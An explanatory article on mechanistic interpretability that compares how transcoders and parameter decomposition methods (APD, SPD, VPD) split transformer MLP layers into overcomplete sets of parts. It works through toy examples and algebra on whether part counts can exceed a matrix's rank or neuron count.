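# Overcomplete decompositions of MLP layers in activation space and weight space

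## What do transcoders and parameter decompositions split an MLP layer into?

Most large language models are transformers, which carry one vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of blocks. Each block adds something to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Inside a block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms each token's vector separately. The MLP layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

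Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what algorithms neural networks have learned, and MLP layers are among its harder cases. An MLP layer's natural parts are its neurons, the coordinates of the hidden vector where the nonlinear function acts. One neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a neuron-by-neuron account is accurate but long and hard to follow. Researchers have therefore looked for other parts. A transcoder is a second, wider layer that imitates the original while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. A parameter decomposition keeps the original layer and writes its weights as a sum of simple pieces, few of which matter on any one token.

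Transcoders and parameter decompositions can both split an MLP layer into an overcomplete set of parts, meaning more parts than the layer has inputs or neurons, depending on which is used for comparison. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, a set of 2,000 parts is overcomplete relative to the inputs but not the neurons. The count matters because readers may infer from a large number of parts that the layer computes more things than it has neurons. Whether that inference is valid depends first on what a part is.

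### The layer and its sizes

The running example is a small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained and then took apart. It has four blocks and 67 million parameters. Leaving out any constant offsets, each of its MLP layers computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

The input $x$ is a list of 768 numbers. The up-projection matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ turns it into 3,072 numbers, one per neuron. GELU then acts on each of these separately. It is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and flattens negative ones to nearly zero. The down-projection matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ turns the result back into 768 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream. The two matrices hold about 4.7 million weights, twice as many as the attention layer in the same block. Some newer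 models use three matrices. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) writes out the layer in Google's Gemma, where the output of one up-projection passes through the nonlinearity and is then multiplied, neuron by neuron, by the output of a second up-projection.

ReLU is a cruder function than GELU but easier to follow in small examples. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron with input weights (2, −1) outputs 5 on the input (3, 1), since 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. On the input (1, 4), the weighted sum is −2, so the neuron outputs 0.

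The size of a matrix can also be measured by its rank, the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two nonzero vectors. For example, $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 1)$ give the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Multiplying an input by this matrix takes the input's dot product with $v$ and scales $u$ by the result. The input (1, 1) has a dot product of 4 with $v$, so the output is (4, 8). The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2, because no single outer product can produce it. A matrix's rank never exceeds the smaller of its two dimensions, so both matrices of the example layer have rank at most 768, even though there are 3,072 neurons between them.

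Researchers expect to find more parts than dimensions because of superposition. A network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this word is French") than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap somewhat. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions. When the training data seldom contain several features at once, networks of this type often space the directions evenly, here as the corners of a pentagon.

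The pentagon shows why superposition works as long as features rarely occur together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, projecting the two-dimensional vector onto the five directions in turn gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A ReLU with a threshold slightly above 0.31 sets the four wrong values to zero and keeps the right one, somewhat reduced. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the projection onto each of their directions is only 0.19, while the projection onto the direction of feature 2, which is absent, is 0.62.

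All this concerns storage. Computation in superposition is the stronger idea that a layer can compute more features than it has neurons, again with small errors. Finding a large number of parts in a layer may or may not be evidence that it does this.

### The transcoder

Transcoders grew out of sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the activations at one point of a network from a few entries in a large dictionary. Sparse autoencoders on either side of an MLP layer describe what goes in and what comes out. The path between the two still runs through thousands of neurons, and the influence of an entry before the layer on an entry after it changes from input to input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that two earlier groups had proposed without exploring, which was to train the dictionary on the layer's whole input-output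 behaviour. Their transcoder is itself an MLP layer with one hidden layer:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $x$ is the original layer's input. Each hidden unit, or latent, has one row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The row is the direction the latent reads, and its dot product with $x$, plus an offset from $b_{\text{enc}}$, determines the latent's activation. The column is the direction the latent writes. The transcoder's output is the sum of these write directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus a constant vector. The number of latents is chosen before training and is usually far larger than the number of input dimensions.

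Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error between the original layer's output and the transcoder's. The second adds up all the activations, so every active latent increases the loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for comparison on the running example using BatchTopK instead of a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens and zeroes the rest, which let them choose the average number of active latents per token directly (they tried 8, 16, 32 and 64).

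Dunefsky and colleagues wanted a connection between transcoder latents that does not depend on the input. A latent's direct contribution to another latent in a later layer's transcoder, at the same token, is its activation times the dot product of its write direction with the later latent's read direction. Only the activation varies with the input. The dot product is fixed once training ends and can be computed from the weights without running the model. They could also use the weights to see which vocabulary items most activate a given early latent. One latent in GPT-2 small responded most to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", apparently because it detects Slavic surnames. In a blind rating of 50 random transcoder latents from a 410-million-parameter model, they found a clear pattern in 41, compared with 38 of 50 for a sparse autoencoder.

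The gain comes with a drawback that bears on the counting question. The loss compares only outputs, so $W_{\text{up}}$, $W_{\text{down}}$ and the 3,072 neurons affect it only through the output they jointly produce. The transcoder has its own nonlinearities, one per latent, and as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, a wider layer of this kind can implement computations that the original architecture could not represent. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the situation to sorting, where different algorithms can produce the same sorted list, so the list isn't enough to tell which one ran.

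There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) examines a variant whose latents write to several layers at once. In a toy Boolean network whose workings are known, such transcoders can match the network's behaviour while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Bushnaq and colleagues found a different sign of the problem in the running example. They trained transcoders for all four MLP layers to preserve the model's final predictions, giving each one the clean input it would get in the original model. Tested the same way, the best of these raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder instead received a residual stream that already contained the errors of the earlier ones, the loss rose by roughly 3. Good copies of the four layers should have given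 similar results under both tests. However, this training objective differs from the layer-by-layer loss above, and transcoders trained with only their own layer replaced held up better.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed fix that matches the transcoder's derivatives, as well as its outputs, to those of the original layer. The transcoder must then respond to small changes in the input as the original does. This leaves less room for it to use a different mechanism, though probably still some.

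### The parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. For each weight matrix $W$ of the network, it looks for a list of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, such that

$$W = \sum_{c} U_c V_c^{\top}$$

up to a small remainder. Each subcomponent works exactly like the outer product in the example of rank. It reads its input along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. In the up-projection of the example layer, $V_c$ has 768 entries and $U_c$ has 3,072, so the subcomponent reads from the residual stream and writes to neurons. In the down-projection the sizes are the other way round. The list may be longer than the rank of the matrix, which raises questions of its own.

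A matrix has endlessly many decompositions of this form, nearly all of them useless. Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for a good one:

- The parts sum to the original weights (parameter faithfulness).
- As few parts as possible matter on any one input.
- The parts that do not matter on an input can go, wholly or partly and in any combination, with almost no change in the output (mechanistic faithfulness).
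- Each part is as simple as possible.

The sum is the easiest of these to get right. Training pushes the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, and any remaining difference goes into one leftover matrix per weight matrix, which makes the sum exact. The leftover matrix has to count as unneeded on every input, and a penalty keeps it small.

The second and third requirements depend on causal importance, a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 that each subcomponent has at each token. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output at that token, and 0 means that removing all or part of it would not. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account by the interpretability company where most of the work took place, gives the example of the knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. On an unrelated prompt, it should be possible to remove that knowledge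 from the weights without harming the model's output.

Measuring these importance values one by one would take far too many runs of the model, so a second neural network learns to predict them from the first network's activations. In the running example, this predictor is a transformer with eight layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Judging by those dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. The predictor only supplies the importance values, and the subcomponents are still pieces of the original matrices.

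The importance values then set limits on an experiment. For each subcomponent the method picks a mask $m_c$, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the subcomponent and so leaves it whole, shrinks it or removes it, by the rule

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top}$$

where $r_c$ is any number from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the mask has to be 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask may land anywhere between 0 and 1. At 0.4, it may land anywhere between 0.4 and 1. The model runs with the masked weights $W'$, and the reconstruction loss is the gap between its next-token probabilities and the original model's. The yardstick for that gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. Nobody can try every combination of masks, so training uses two samples of them. One set has random $r_c$. For the other, an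 optimiser searches for the values of $r_c$ that do the most damage. A further penalty pushes every $g_c$ towards zero, and only the subcomponents whose loss would hurt the output can resist it.

The test has to cover any combination of the unneeded parts because a decomposition can pass a simpler test, which removes them all at once, without reflecting how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues construct an example. For every training example, it has a part that reproduces the model's output on that example and is marked important only there. One last part, never marked important, makes the parts add up to the correct sum. This decomposition passes the simpler test perfectly with a single part active per input, but it is just a lookup table. It fails when the masks leave some of the supposedly unneeded parts switched on, because those parts then alter outputs they should not affect.

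The published decomposition meets this standard only partly. After 20 steps of adversarial search, masks that leave intact everything the predictor marked as fully important raise the divergence to 0.83. The divergence reaches 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, which means the model's predictions have broken down. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is within reach, but they do not want complete robustness. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits always produce a little interference, and an adversary with enough freedom can make it all add up in one direction. They leave open how much robustness is sensible to aim for.

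The last requirement, simplicity, comes mostly from restricting each subcomponent to rank one. But a rank-one subcomponent can still do two unrelated jobs. Some early subcomponents did one job when the input's projection onto $V_c$ was positive and another when it was negative. An extra penalty is therefore larger for one subcomponent that matters on half of all tokens than for two that each matter on a quarter, which favours splitting the jobs between subcomponents.

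The method reached this form in three steps. In January 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in which each part was a vector as large as the entire network. APD used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to an output, then ran the network again with only the top few parts, a number fixed in advance. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks. In June 2025 Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified APD's problems as its memory use, the need to guess the number of active parts beforehand, and the unreliability of gradient estimates. Their method, SPD, split each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, replaced the gradient estimates and the fixed number with learned causal importance, and tested the result with random masks. It handled harder toy networks than APD could. On language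 models, random masks were not a strict enough test, because an adversary could still find combinations that did worse than chance. The April 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), added the adversarial masks and the penalty on frequent use, and replaced the tiny importance predictor for each subcomponent with a single shared one. VPD decomposed a whole language model, covering all 24 weight matrices in its four blocks.

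### One token through both

A toy layer shows what the two kinds of part do. It has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and two outputs. The rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the rows of $W_{\text{down}}$ are (½, ½, −½) and (−½, ½, ½). Suppose the first input measures how French a token looks and the second measures how much it looks like computer code.

A clearly French token has the input (2, 0). The three neurons receive 2, 2 and 0, the ReLU leaves these values unchanged, and the output is (2, 0). A code token, with input (0, 2), would give the neurons 0, 2 and 2. The middle neuron fires for both tokens, so its activation alone doesn't show whether a token is French or code.

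The table follows the French token through a transcoder with four latents and through a decomposition with two subcomponents per matrix.

| Part | Direction it reads | Reading on this token | Direction it writes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | inputs (1, 0) | 2 | outputs (0.95, 0) | (1.9, 0) |
| Latent 2 | inputs (0, 1) | 0 | outputs (0, 0.95) | none |
| Latent 3 | inputs (1, 1), offset −3 | −1, so 0 after ReLU | outputs (0.1, 0.1) | none |
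| Latent 4 | inputs (−1, 1), offset −1 | −3, so 0 after ReLU | outputs (0, 0.1) | none |
| Up-subcomponent A | inputs (1, 0) | 2 | neurons (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Up-subcomponent B | inputs (0, 1) | 0 | neurons (0, 1, 1) | none |
| Down-subcomponent A | neurons (½, ½, −½) | 2 | outputs (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Down-subcomponent B | neurons (−½, ½, ½) | 0 | outputs (0, 1) | none |

In the transcoder, only latent 1 is active on this token. It maps the inputs directly to the outputs, without using the layer's three neurons. The result, (1.9, 0), is off by 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the loss on this token is 0.01 for the squared error plus 0.02 for the activation of 2. Latents 3 and 4 make small corrections on other tokens. For instance, latent 3 fires when a token looks both French and like code, and raises the output to exactly (2, 2) on the input (2, 2), although the original layer has no separate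 mechanism for that case.

The parameter decomposition uses two subcomponents for the same job, one on each side of the layer's own neurons. Up-subcomponent A drives neurons 1 and 2, the layer applies its original ReLU, and down-subcomponent A maps the result to the output. Both A subcomponents have causal importance 1 on this token. The two B subcomponents read a value of zero, so multiplying them by any masks, such as 0.3 and 0.8, leaves the output at (2, 0). Their causal importance can therefore be 0.

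The masks discourage subcomponents that merely cancel each other. Suppose the decomposition of $W_{\text{up}}$ also contained a subcomponent that reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 0, 0), and another that is its exact negative. The subcomponents would still sum to $W_{\text{up}}$, and removing both of the new ones would change nothing. But if a mask keeps the first and removes the second, the neurons receive 4, 2 and 0, and the output becomes (3, −1). So neither can have importance 0 on French tokens. The pair would add two important subcomponents on every such token without any benefit, so the penalty on importance pushes training to remove it.

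In a real layer, the contributions of all the up-subcomponents add up at each neuron before GELU acts, so the effect of one can depend on which others are present. The decomposition alone does not describe this dependence. Bushnaq and colleagues measured it roughly and found that most pairs interact weakly. The strong interactions were mainly within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few that interact with nearly all the others. They consider these results preliminary. Transcoder latents avoid this problem within a layer because each has its own nonlinearity, but they do so by replacing the original neurons.

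A latent spans the whole MLP layer, whereas a subcomponent spans a single matrix. In the running example, a latent has 768 weights for reading from the residual stream and 768 for writing to it, and a subcomponent has 3,840 weights. An MLP layer therefore has one set of latents and two sets of subcomponents, one for $W_{\text{up}}$ and one for $W_{\text{down}}$, each with its own count.

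## Can a weight matrix be split into more parts than its rank?

Yes, and an MLP layer comes with such a split ready-made. The up-projection of the running example has 3,072 rows of 768 weights, one row per neuron. Keep the first row, set everything else to zero, and the result is a rank-one matrix: the outer product of a vector that picks out neuron 1 and that neuron's input weights. Repeating this for every row gives 3,072 rank-one matrices. They sum to the original exactly, although its rank is at most 768. The down-projection splits the same way by columns:

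$$W_{\text{up}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} e_i\,w_i^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{down}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} d_i\,e_i^{\top}$$

The vector $w_i$ contains the input weights of neuron $i$, $d_i$ contains its output weights, and $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it, so a matrix can be split into more rank-one parts than its rank.

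This split even does well on some of the requirements for a good decomposition. In a ReLU layer without biases, if a neuron receives −2, masking its row changes that input to a value between −2 and 0, and the ReLU still outputs zero. Masking the neuron's column in the down-projection also changes nothing, because the column is multiplied by zero. The parts belonging to neurons that output zero can therefore be masked in any combination. With GELU, a neuron with a negative input still outputs a small value, with a magnitude of at most about 0.17.

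Splitting by neuron can use more parts per token than necessary. In the toy layer with French and code inputs, the French token activates two of the three neurons, so this split needs two parts per matrix where subcomponent A alone was enough. Parameter decomposition looks for splits that need fewer parts per token.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts with mutually perpendicular read directions and mutually perpendicular write directions. That decomposition has exactly as many parts as the matrix's rank, which is at most 768 here. Their method allows more parts and chooses them by their effect on the model's output, after the nonlinearities, whereas singular value decomposition uses only the matrix.

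### Which yardstick to use

The layer's neurons already supply 3,072 parts, so finding 1,000 or 2,000 subcomponents in one of these matrices is not evidence for or against superposition, even though both numbers exceed the rank. The neuron count is a better baseline than the rank. It is also the usual baseline for transcoders, whose latents each have their own nonlinearity, as neurons do.

Exceeding the neuron count is easy too if the parts only have to add up. Cut every row in half, so that each half carries half the weight, and there are 6,144 parts. The blogger guydar, in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, proposes something close to this as a starting point for training: copy each neuron's weights several times, rescale the copies and add a little noise so that they can drift apart. The proposal is untested. It builds on the observation that a gated MLP layer,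 the kind with three matrices, already looks like a decomposition with one term per neuron. Each neuron contributes

$$g_i(x)\,(u_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot x)\,p_i$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its two sets of input weights, $p_i$ is its set of output weights and $g_i$ is a gate between 0 and 1, much like a causal importance value. The gate comes from the layer's own nonlinearity.

The penalty on importance stops a parameter decomposition from filling up with copies. If a useful part is split in half, both halves are needed whenever the original was, so two parts have importance 1 instead of one. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the SPD paper that penalties on activations can behave differently. If the penalty is the square of an activation, one latent at strength 2 has a penalty of 4, while two latents at strength 1 have a total penalty of 2, so splitting lowers the penalty. Importance doesn't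 shrink when a part splits, so squaring it doesn't reward splitting.

If the parts only have to sum to the weight matrix, then, there can be any number of them. It is harder to say how many there can be if each part must also perform its own function and the others can be left out while it does so.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example that interpretability researchers have used to discuss this takes the matrix $W = 5I$, which multiplies every two-dimensional input by 5. Suppose the network represents three features in those two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart:

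$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.866)$$

The natural decomposition has one part per feature, which reads along $f_c$ and writes five times $f_c$. On its own feature each part gives exactly the right output. The trouble comes from the sum:

$$5f_1f_1^{\top} + 5f_2f_2^{\top} + 5f_3f_3^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.25&-2.17\\-2.17&3.75\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.25&2.17\\2.17&3.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}7.5&0\\0&7.5\end{pmatrix}$$

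The parts sum to 7.5 times the identity instead of 5 times. Because the directions overlap, each part also responds to the other two features, and these extra responses add up when all three parts are active.

Multiplying every part by 2/3 makes the parts sum to the matrix. But with only its own part switched on, feature 1 now produces (3.33, 0), where the matrix produces (5, 0). The other two parts supply the missing 1.67. If one of them is removed, the output is too short and points about 19 degrees away from the correct direction. Each of the three features therefore needs all three parts, which gives nine importance values of 1 in total.

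Two parts do better. One writes along $f_1$ and the other along $f_2$, with read directions (1, 0.58) and (0, 1.15) and an overall factor of 5, so that each part outputs zero on the other's feature. Features 1 and 2 then need one part each, and feature 3, which equals $-(f_1+f_2)$, needs both, for a total of four across the three features. The choice of feature 3 is arbitrary, since the parts could write along any two of the three features and work equally well. Little can therefore be concluded from which two parts training finds.

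A transcoder avoids this difficulty because its parts don't have to sum to the original matrix. Suppose it has three latents, each of which reads along one of the three feature directions and writes five times that direction. When only feature 1 is present, the latents read 1, −0.5 and −0.5, the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, and the one active latent produces exactly the right output. However, the transcoder gets combinations wrong. When features 1 and 2 are both present, latents 1 and 2 each read 0.5, latent 3 reads −1 and is set to zero, and the output is half of what it should be. So the same matrix, computing the same function, can yield three well-behaved latents but only two well-behaved subcomponents.

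### Why the count stops at the number of inputs

The example generalises with a little algebra. What follows is a short calculation under strong assumptions, not a theorem from the literature.

Suppose a matrix $W$ takes $d$-dimensional inputs, the network uses $N$ feature directions $f_1,\dots,f_N$, and there is one part $u_cv_c^{\top}$ for each feature. The direction $f_c$ that represents a feature can differ from the direction $v_c$ that reads it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a related distinction between linear representation, which lets researchers change a model's behaviour by moving its activations along a direction, and linear accessibility, which lets a linear probe read the feature.

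Three assumptions are enough:

- On its own feature, each part alone gives the full output of the matrix. Scaling the vectors so that $v_c\cdot f_c = 1$, this means $u_c = Wf_c$.
- The parts sum to $W$.
- $W$ sends no nonzero input to zero.

Putting the first assumption into the second gives

$$W = \sum_c Wf_c\,v_c^{\top} = W\Big(\sum_c f_cv_c^{\top}\Big)$$

By the third assumption, two different inputs can never give the same output, so the bracket must be the identity matrix. Now take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, on both sides. The trace of $f_cv_c^{\top}$ is $v_c\cdot f_c$, which is 1, and the trace of the identity is $d$. Hence

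$$N = d$$

There are exactly as many parts as input dimensions. With three features in two dimensions, the traces are 3 and 2, and their ratio, 1.5, is the factor by which the natural parts overshot. If the up-projection in the running example has full rank, it would have 768 parts, however many neurons it feeds.

The calculation assumes only that each part works with all the others removed, and that the parts together make up the original matrix. It doesn't use the strict mask test. Real decompositions can still have more than $d$ parts, but only by breaking one of the assumptions.

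### How a decomposition can get past the limit

The third assumption fails for every down-projection in the running example. The matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it maps a subspace of at least 2,304 input dimensions to zero. The trace argument therefore no longer fixes the number of parts, though the mask test still limits it. If switching any unneeded part on or off must leave the matrix's output unchanged, each part must output exactly zero on every other part's feature. This requires the feature directions to be independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others, and a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ independent directions. For the down-projection, $d$ is 3,072, and splitting the matrix by neuron gives that many parts.

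For the up-projection, the more promising way around the rank limit is to use the nonlinearity that follows it. The first assumption requires each part to reproduce the whole output of the matrix, but a ReLU may discard much of that output. In the pentagon example, with five features in two dimensions, a network can read the features back out using a matrix with five rows, one per feature direction, followed by a ReLU with a threshold slightly above 0.31, as before. When only feature 1 is present, only row 1's output exceeds the threshold, so row 1 alone would give the same result. The other rows can have any masks between 0 and 1, because no mask in that range can raise their outputs above the threshold.

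In this example, the five parts read from two dimensions, sum exactly to the matrix, and do one job each. The part for feature 1 doesn't reproduce all five readings, but the difference doesn't affect anything after the ReLU. However, when features 1 and 3 are active together, row 2 fires even though feature 2 is absent. A faithful decomposition has to count row 2 as important in that case, because it must account for everything the network does, including its mistakes.

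Five is also the number of outputs, so this is again the split by neuron. Getting more parts than neurons this way requires features that share neurons. Such constructions exist in theory, and Bushnaq and colleagues mention one with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of 21 neurons.

A decomposition can also let several parts work together on one input. The three rescaled parts of $5I$ do this when the input features are each perpendicular to one of $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, instead of along them. The input (0, 1) has a dot product of zero with $f_1$, so part 1 may be on or off, while parts 2 and 3 together produce (0, 5), exactly as the matrix does. Three parts therefore pass the strictest mask test on two input dimensions, without a nonlinearity. This split has no advantage, however, because each of the three inputs needs two parts, six in total, while a pair of parts chosen as before would need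 only four. A penalty on importance would push training towards the pair.

When a group of parts is always active together, the split between them is arbitrary, because countless other sets would have the same sum. A comment in the online discussion of the language-model decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. The number of parts would then reflect the group's rank rather than the number of circuits.

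Tolerating small errors, such as the interference that superposition always brings, does little by itself to raise the number of parts. For $N$ evenly spread feature directions in $d$ dimensions, the natural parts sum to $N/d$ times the matrix, so after rescaling, each part supplies only a fraction $d/N$ of its own output. With 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, that is a quarter, a shortfall of 75 percent. A tolerance of 5 percent would allow only about 5 percent more parts than dimensions. Tolerating small errors helps much more when a threshold removes them, as in the pentagon. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest estimating how much interference superposition would produce and accepting no reconstruction error larger than that.

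### What SPD found in networks with known answers

The best-known demonstration that a parameter decomposition can exceed the rank comes from the same paper. Its network squeezes five input features into two dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Each of the five numbers in $x$ is nonzero with probability 0.05, and the nonzero values lie between 0 and 1. The matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, and after training its columns point to the corners of a pentagon. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for $W$. Five of them each learned one column, and training shrank the other fifteen to almost nothing. Goodfire describes these fifteen as superfluous for replicating the network.

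The subcomponents pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 (1 is a perfect match), and were on average 99.3 percent as long. APD, the older method, had produced parts about 10 percent too short. SPD did equally well on a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions.

Five parts are overcomplete relative to the matrix's rank of 2, but $W$ also has five inputs. Each feature enters on its own input line, so no two features overlap until after the matrix has acted, and the subcomponents are the columns of $W$. The algebra above allows exactly this number. The result shows that SPD finds the right parts among many candidates and discards the rest, but it doesn't show a matrix reading more features than it has input dimensions.

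Bushnaq and colleagues built that case as well, by inserting a 2×2 identity matrix in the middle of the network:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\,I\,Wx + b)$$

The five features are already compressed into two dimensions when they reach the identity matrix, much as the three features were when they reached $5I$. SPD again found five subcomponents for $W$, but only two for the identity. In the larger version, it found 40 for $W$ and ten for the identity. APD failed to find the right parts in this network.

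Whether two is the right answer is debatable. In the online discussion of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, a reader objected that five sparse features pass through the identity, so five rank-one maps would hold the important information. On this view, the parts of a network in superposition should add up to more than its weights, since the same weights serve several computations at once. The reply in the method's defence was that the identity does one thing to the whole space, so splitting it by feature would make sense only if the network did something different with each feature. More generally, the disagreement is about whether to count the features that pass through a matrix or the operations it performs on them. Transcoders tend to count the features.

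In a third toy network, the number of subcomponents exceeds both the matrix's rank and the neuron count. The network has 100 input features in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions and one MLP layer with 50 neurons, and its task is to compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for every feature. SPD split the up-projection into 100 subcomponents, one per feature. That was the most it could use, but in versions of the network with two and three MLP layers the limits were 400 and 500, and SPD used 100 and 102, still about one per feature.

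Even here, the number of parts is less informative than it seems. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost certainly independent, so, as the same reader pointed out, there are read directions that pick out each feature with no interference. This holds whatever the matrix does next, so even a matrix leading to a single neuron would split neatly into 100 parts. A split like this, with more parts than neurons, isn't possible in the running example, because its residual stream has 768 dimensions, a quarter of its neuron count.

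SPD split the toy network's down-projection differently, into 50 subcomponents, and a single active feature made many of them important at once. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret the 50 as one component of rank 50 that maps the whole hidden layer back to the residual stream. APD had earlier split the same matrix into 100 parts, one per feature. They now attribute that result to a badly chosen setting for the number of active parts. One reason to expect a single component, given in the online defence of SPD, is that reading each circuit's result separately from shared neurons is so noisy that a network would often do better to apply one linear map to everything.

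The reader also suspected that SPD could never split a matrix into more parts than the larger of its two dimensions. According to the reply, it can because of the nonlinearities, but none of the paper's toy networks shows this directly. The only evidence given was an early decomposition of one matrix in a tiny language model, which had far more live subcomponents than the matrix's larger dimension, and it came with a warning not to rely on it. According to the reply, a network still cannot have more circuits than weights, but this limit rules out very little, since it allows about 2.4 million circuits for the up-projection of the running example.

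### Do a network's mechanisms add up?

Behind all these cases lies an assumption that researchers call weight linearity. It holds that the weights are a sum of parts, each sufficient to carry out its own mechanism. Suppose a network has three mechanisms A, B and C, and write $\theta_{AB}$ for the weights of a network with C removed. Weight linearity requires

$$\theta_{ABC} = \theta_{AB} + \theta_C = \theta_A + \theta_B + \theta_C$$

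and likewise for every other grouping. A weaker demand is that for each removal there be some setting of the original weights that achieves it, without those settings having to add up. Some researchers call this mechanistic faithfulness too, in a looser sense than the mask test, which builds the addition in from the start.

If each feature counts as a mechanism, the matrix $5I$ does not meet even the weaker demand. Removing feature 3 would require a 2×2 matrix that still multiplies $f_1$ and $f_2$ by 5 but sends $f_3$ to zero. No such matrix exists. Since $f_3 = -(f_1+f_2)$, any matrix that multiplies $f_1$ and $f_2$ by 5 must also multiply $f_3$ by 5. If no change to the weights can stop the matrix from scaling one feature without affecting the others, there is a good case that it contains one mechanism rather than three.

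Description length gives another reason. With 100 million feature directions in the same two dimensions, the matrix would still consist of four numbers, but listing 100 million parts would take hundreds of millions. A description so much longer than the matrix itself is hard to call an explanation. This argument fits the general aim of parameter decomposition. Apollo Research (2025), which developed APD, describes APD's training losses as a proxy for the total description length, per data point, of the parts that influence the output.

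However, a method that only kept the number of active parts per data point low might well result in the 100 million parts, because one rank-one part per input looks shorter than a rank-two matrix on every input, however many parts are in the list. The sum requirement and the masks rule these parts out, much as they rule out the lookup table described earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues note that when the masks switch on many such parts at once, the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction.

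It is still unclear how far weight linearity holds in trained networks. In its favour, the known theoretical schemes for packing many circuits into shared neurons satisfy it. According to the reply to SPD's critic, the circuits' weights sum to the network's weights in one such framework, and attempts to find a general framework without this property failed.

The way a single neuron combines its inputs counts against this. Suppose a ReLU neuron with a threshold of 1 receives 0.8 from one mechanism and 0.7 from another. It outputs 0.5 when both are present, but nothing when either is removed. Removing one mechanism effectively changes the threshold for the other, so the two do not operate independently, and a network would need special weights to avoid this everywhere. The five-feature network cannot settle the question, because each weight in its matrix belongs to exactly one part.

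The decomposed language model is a better test, since its neurons respond to unrelated things. Its original prediction loss is 2.71. With all subcomponents switched on and the leftover matrices removed, Bushnaq and colleagues measured 2.72, so the parts add up to nearly the original. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero on each token raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training compute. Randomly masking the unneeded parts gave 2.84. The needed parts therefore preserve much of the model's performance without the others, but not all of it. These losses don't show whether the remaining gap comes from mechanisms that fail to add up or from a predictor that marked some necessary parts as unneeded.

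## What would computation in superposition look like in each count?

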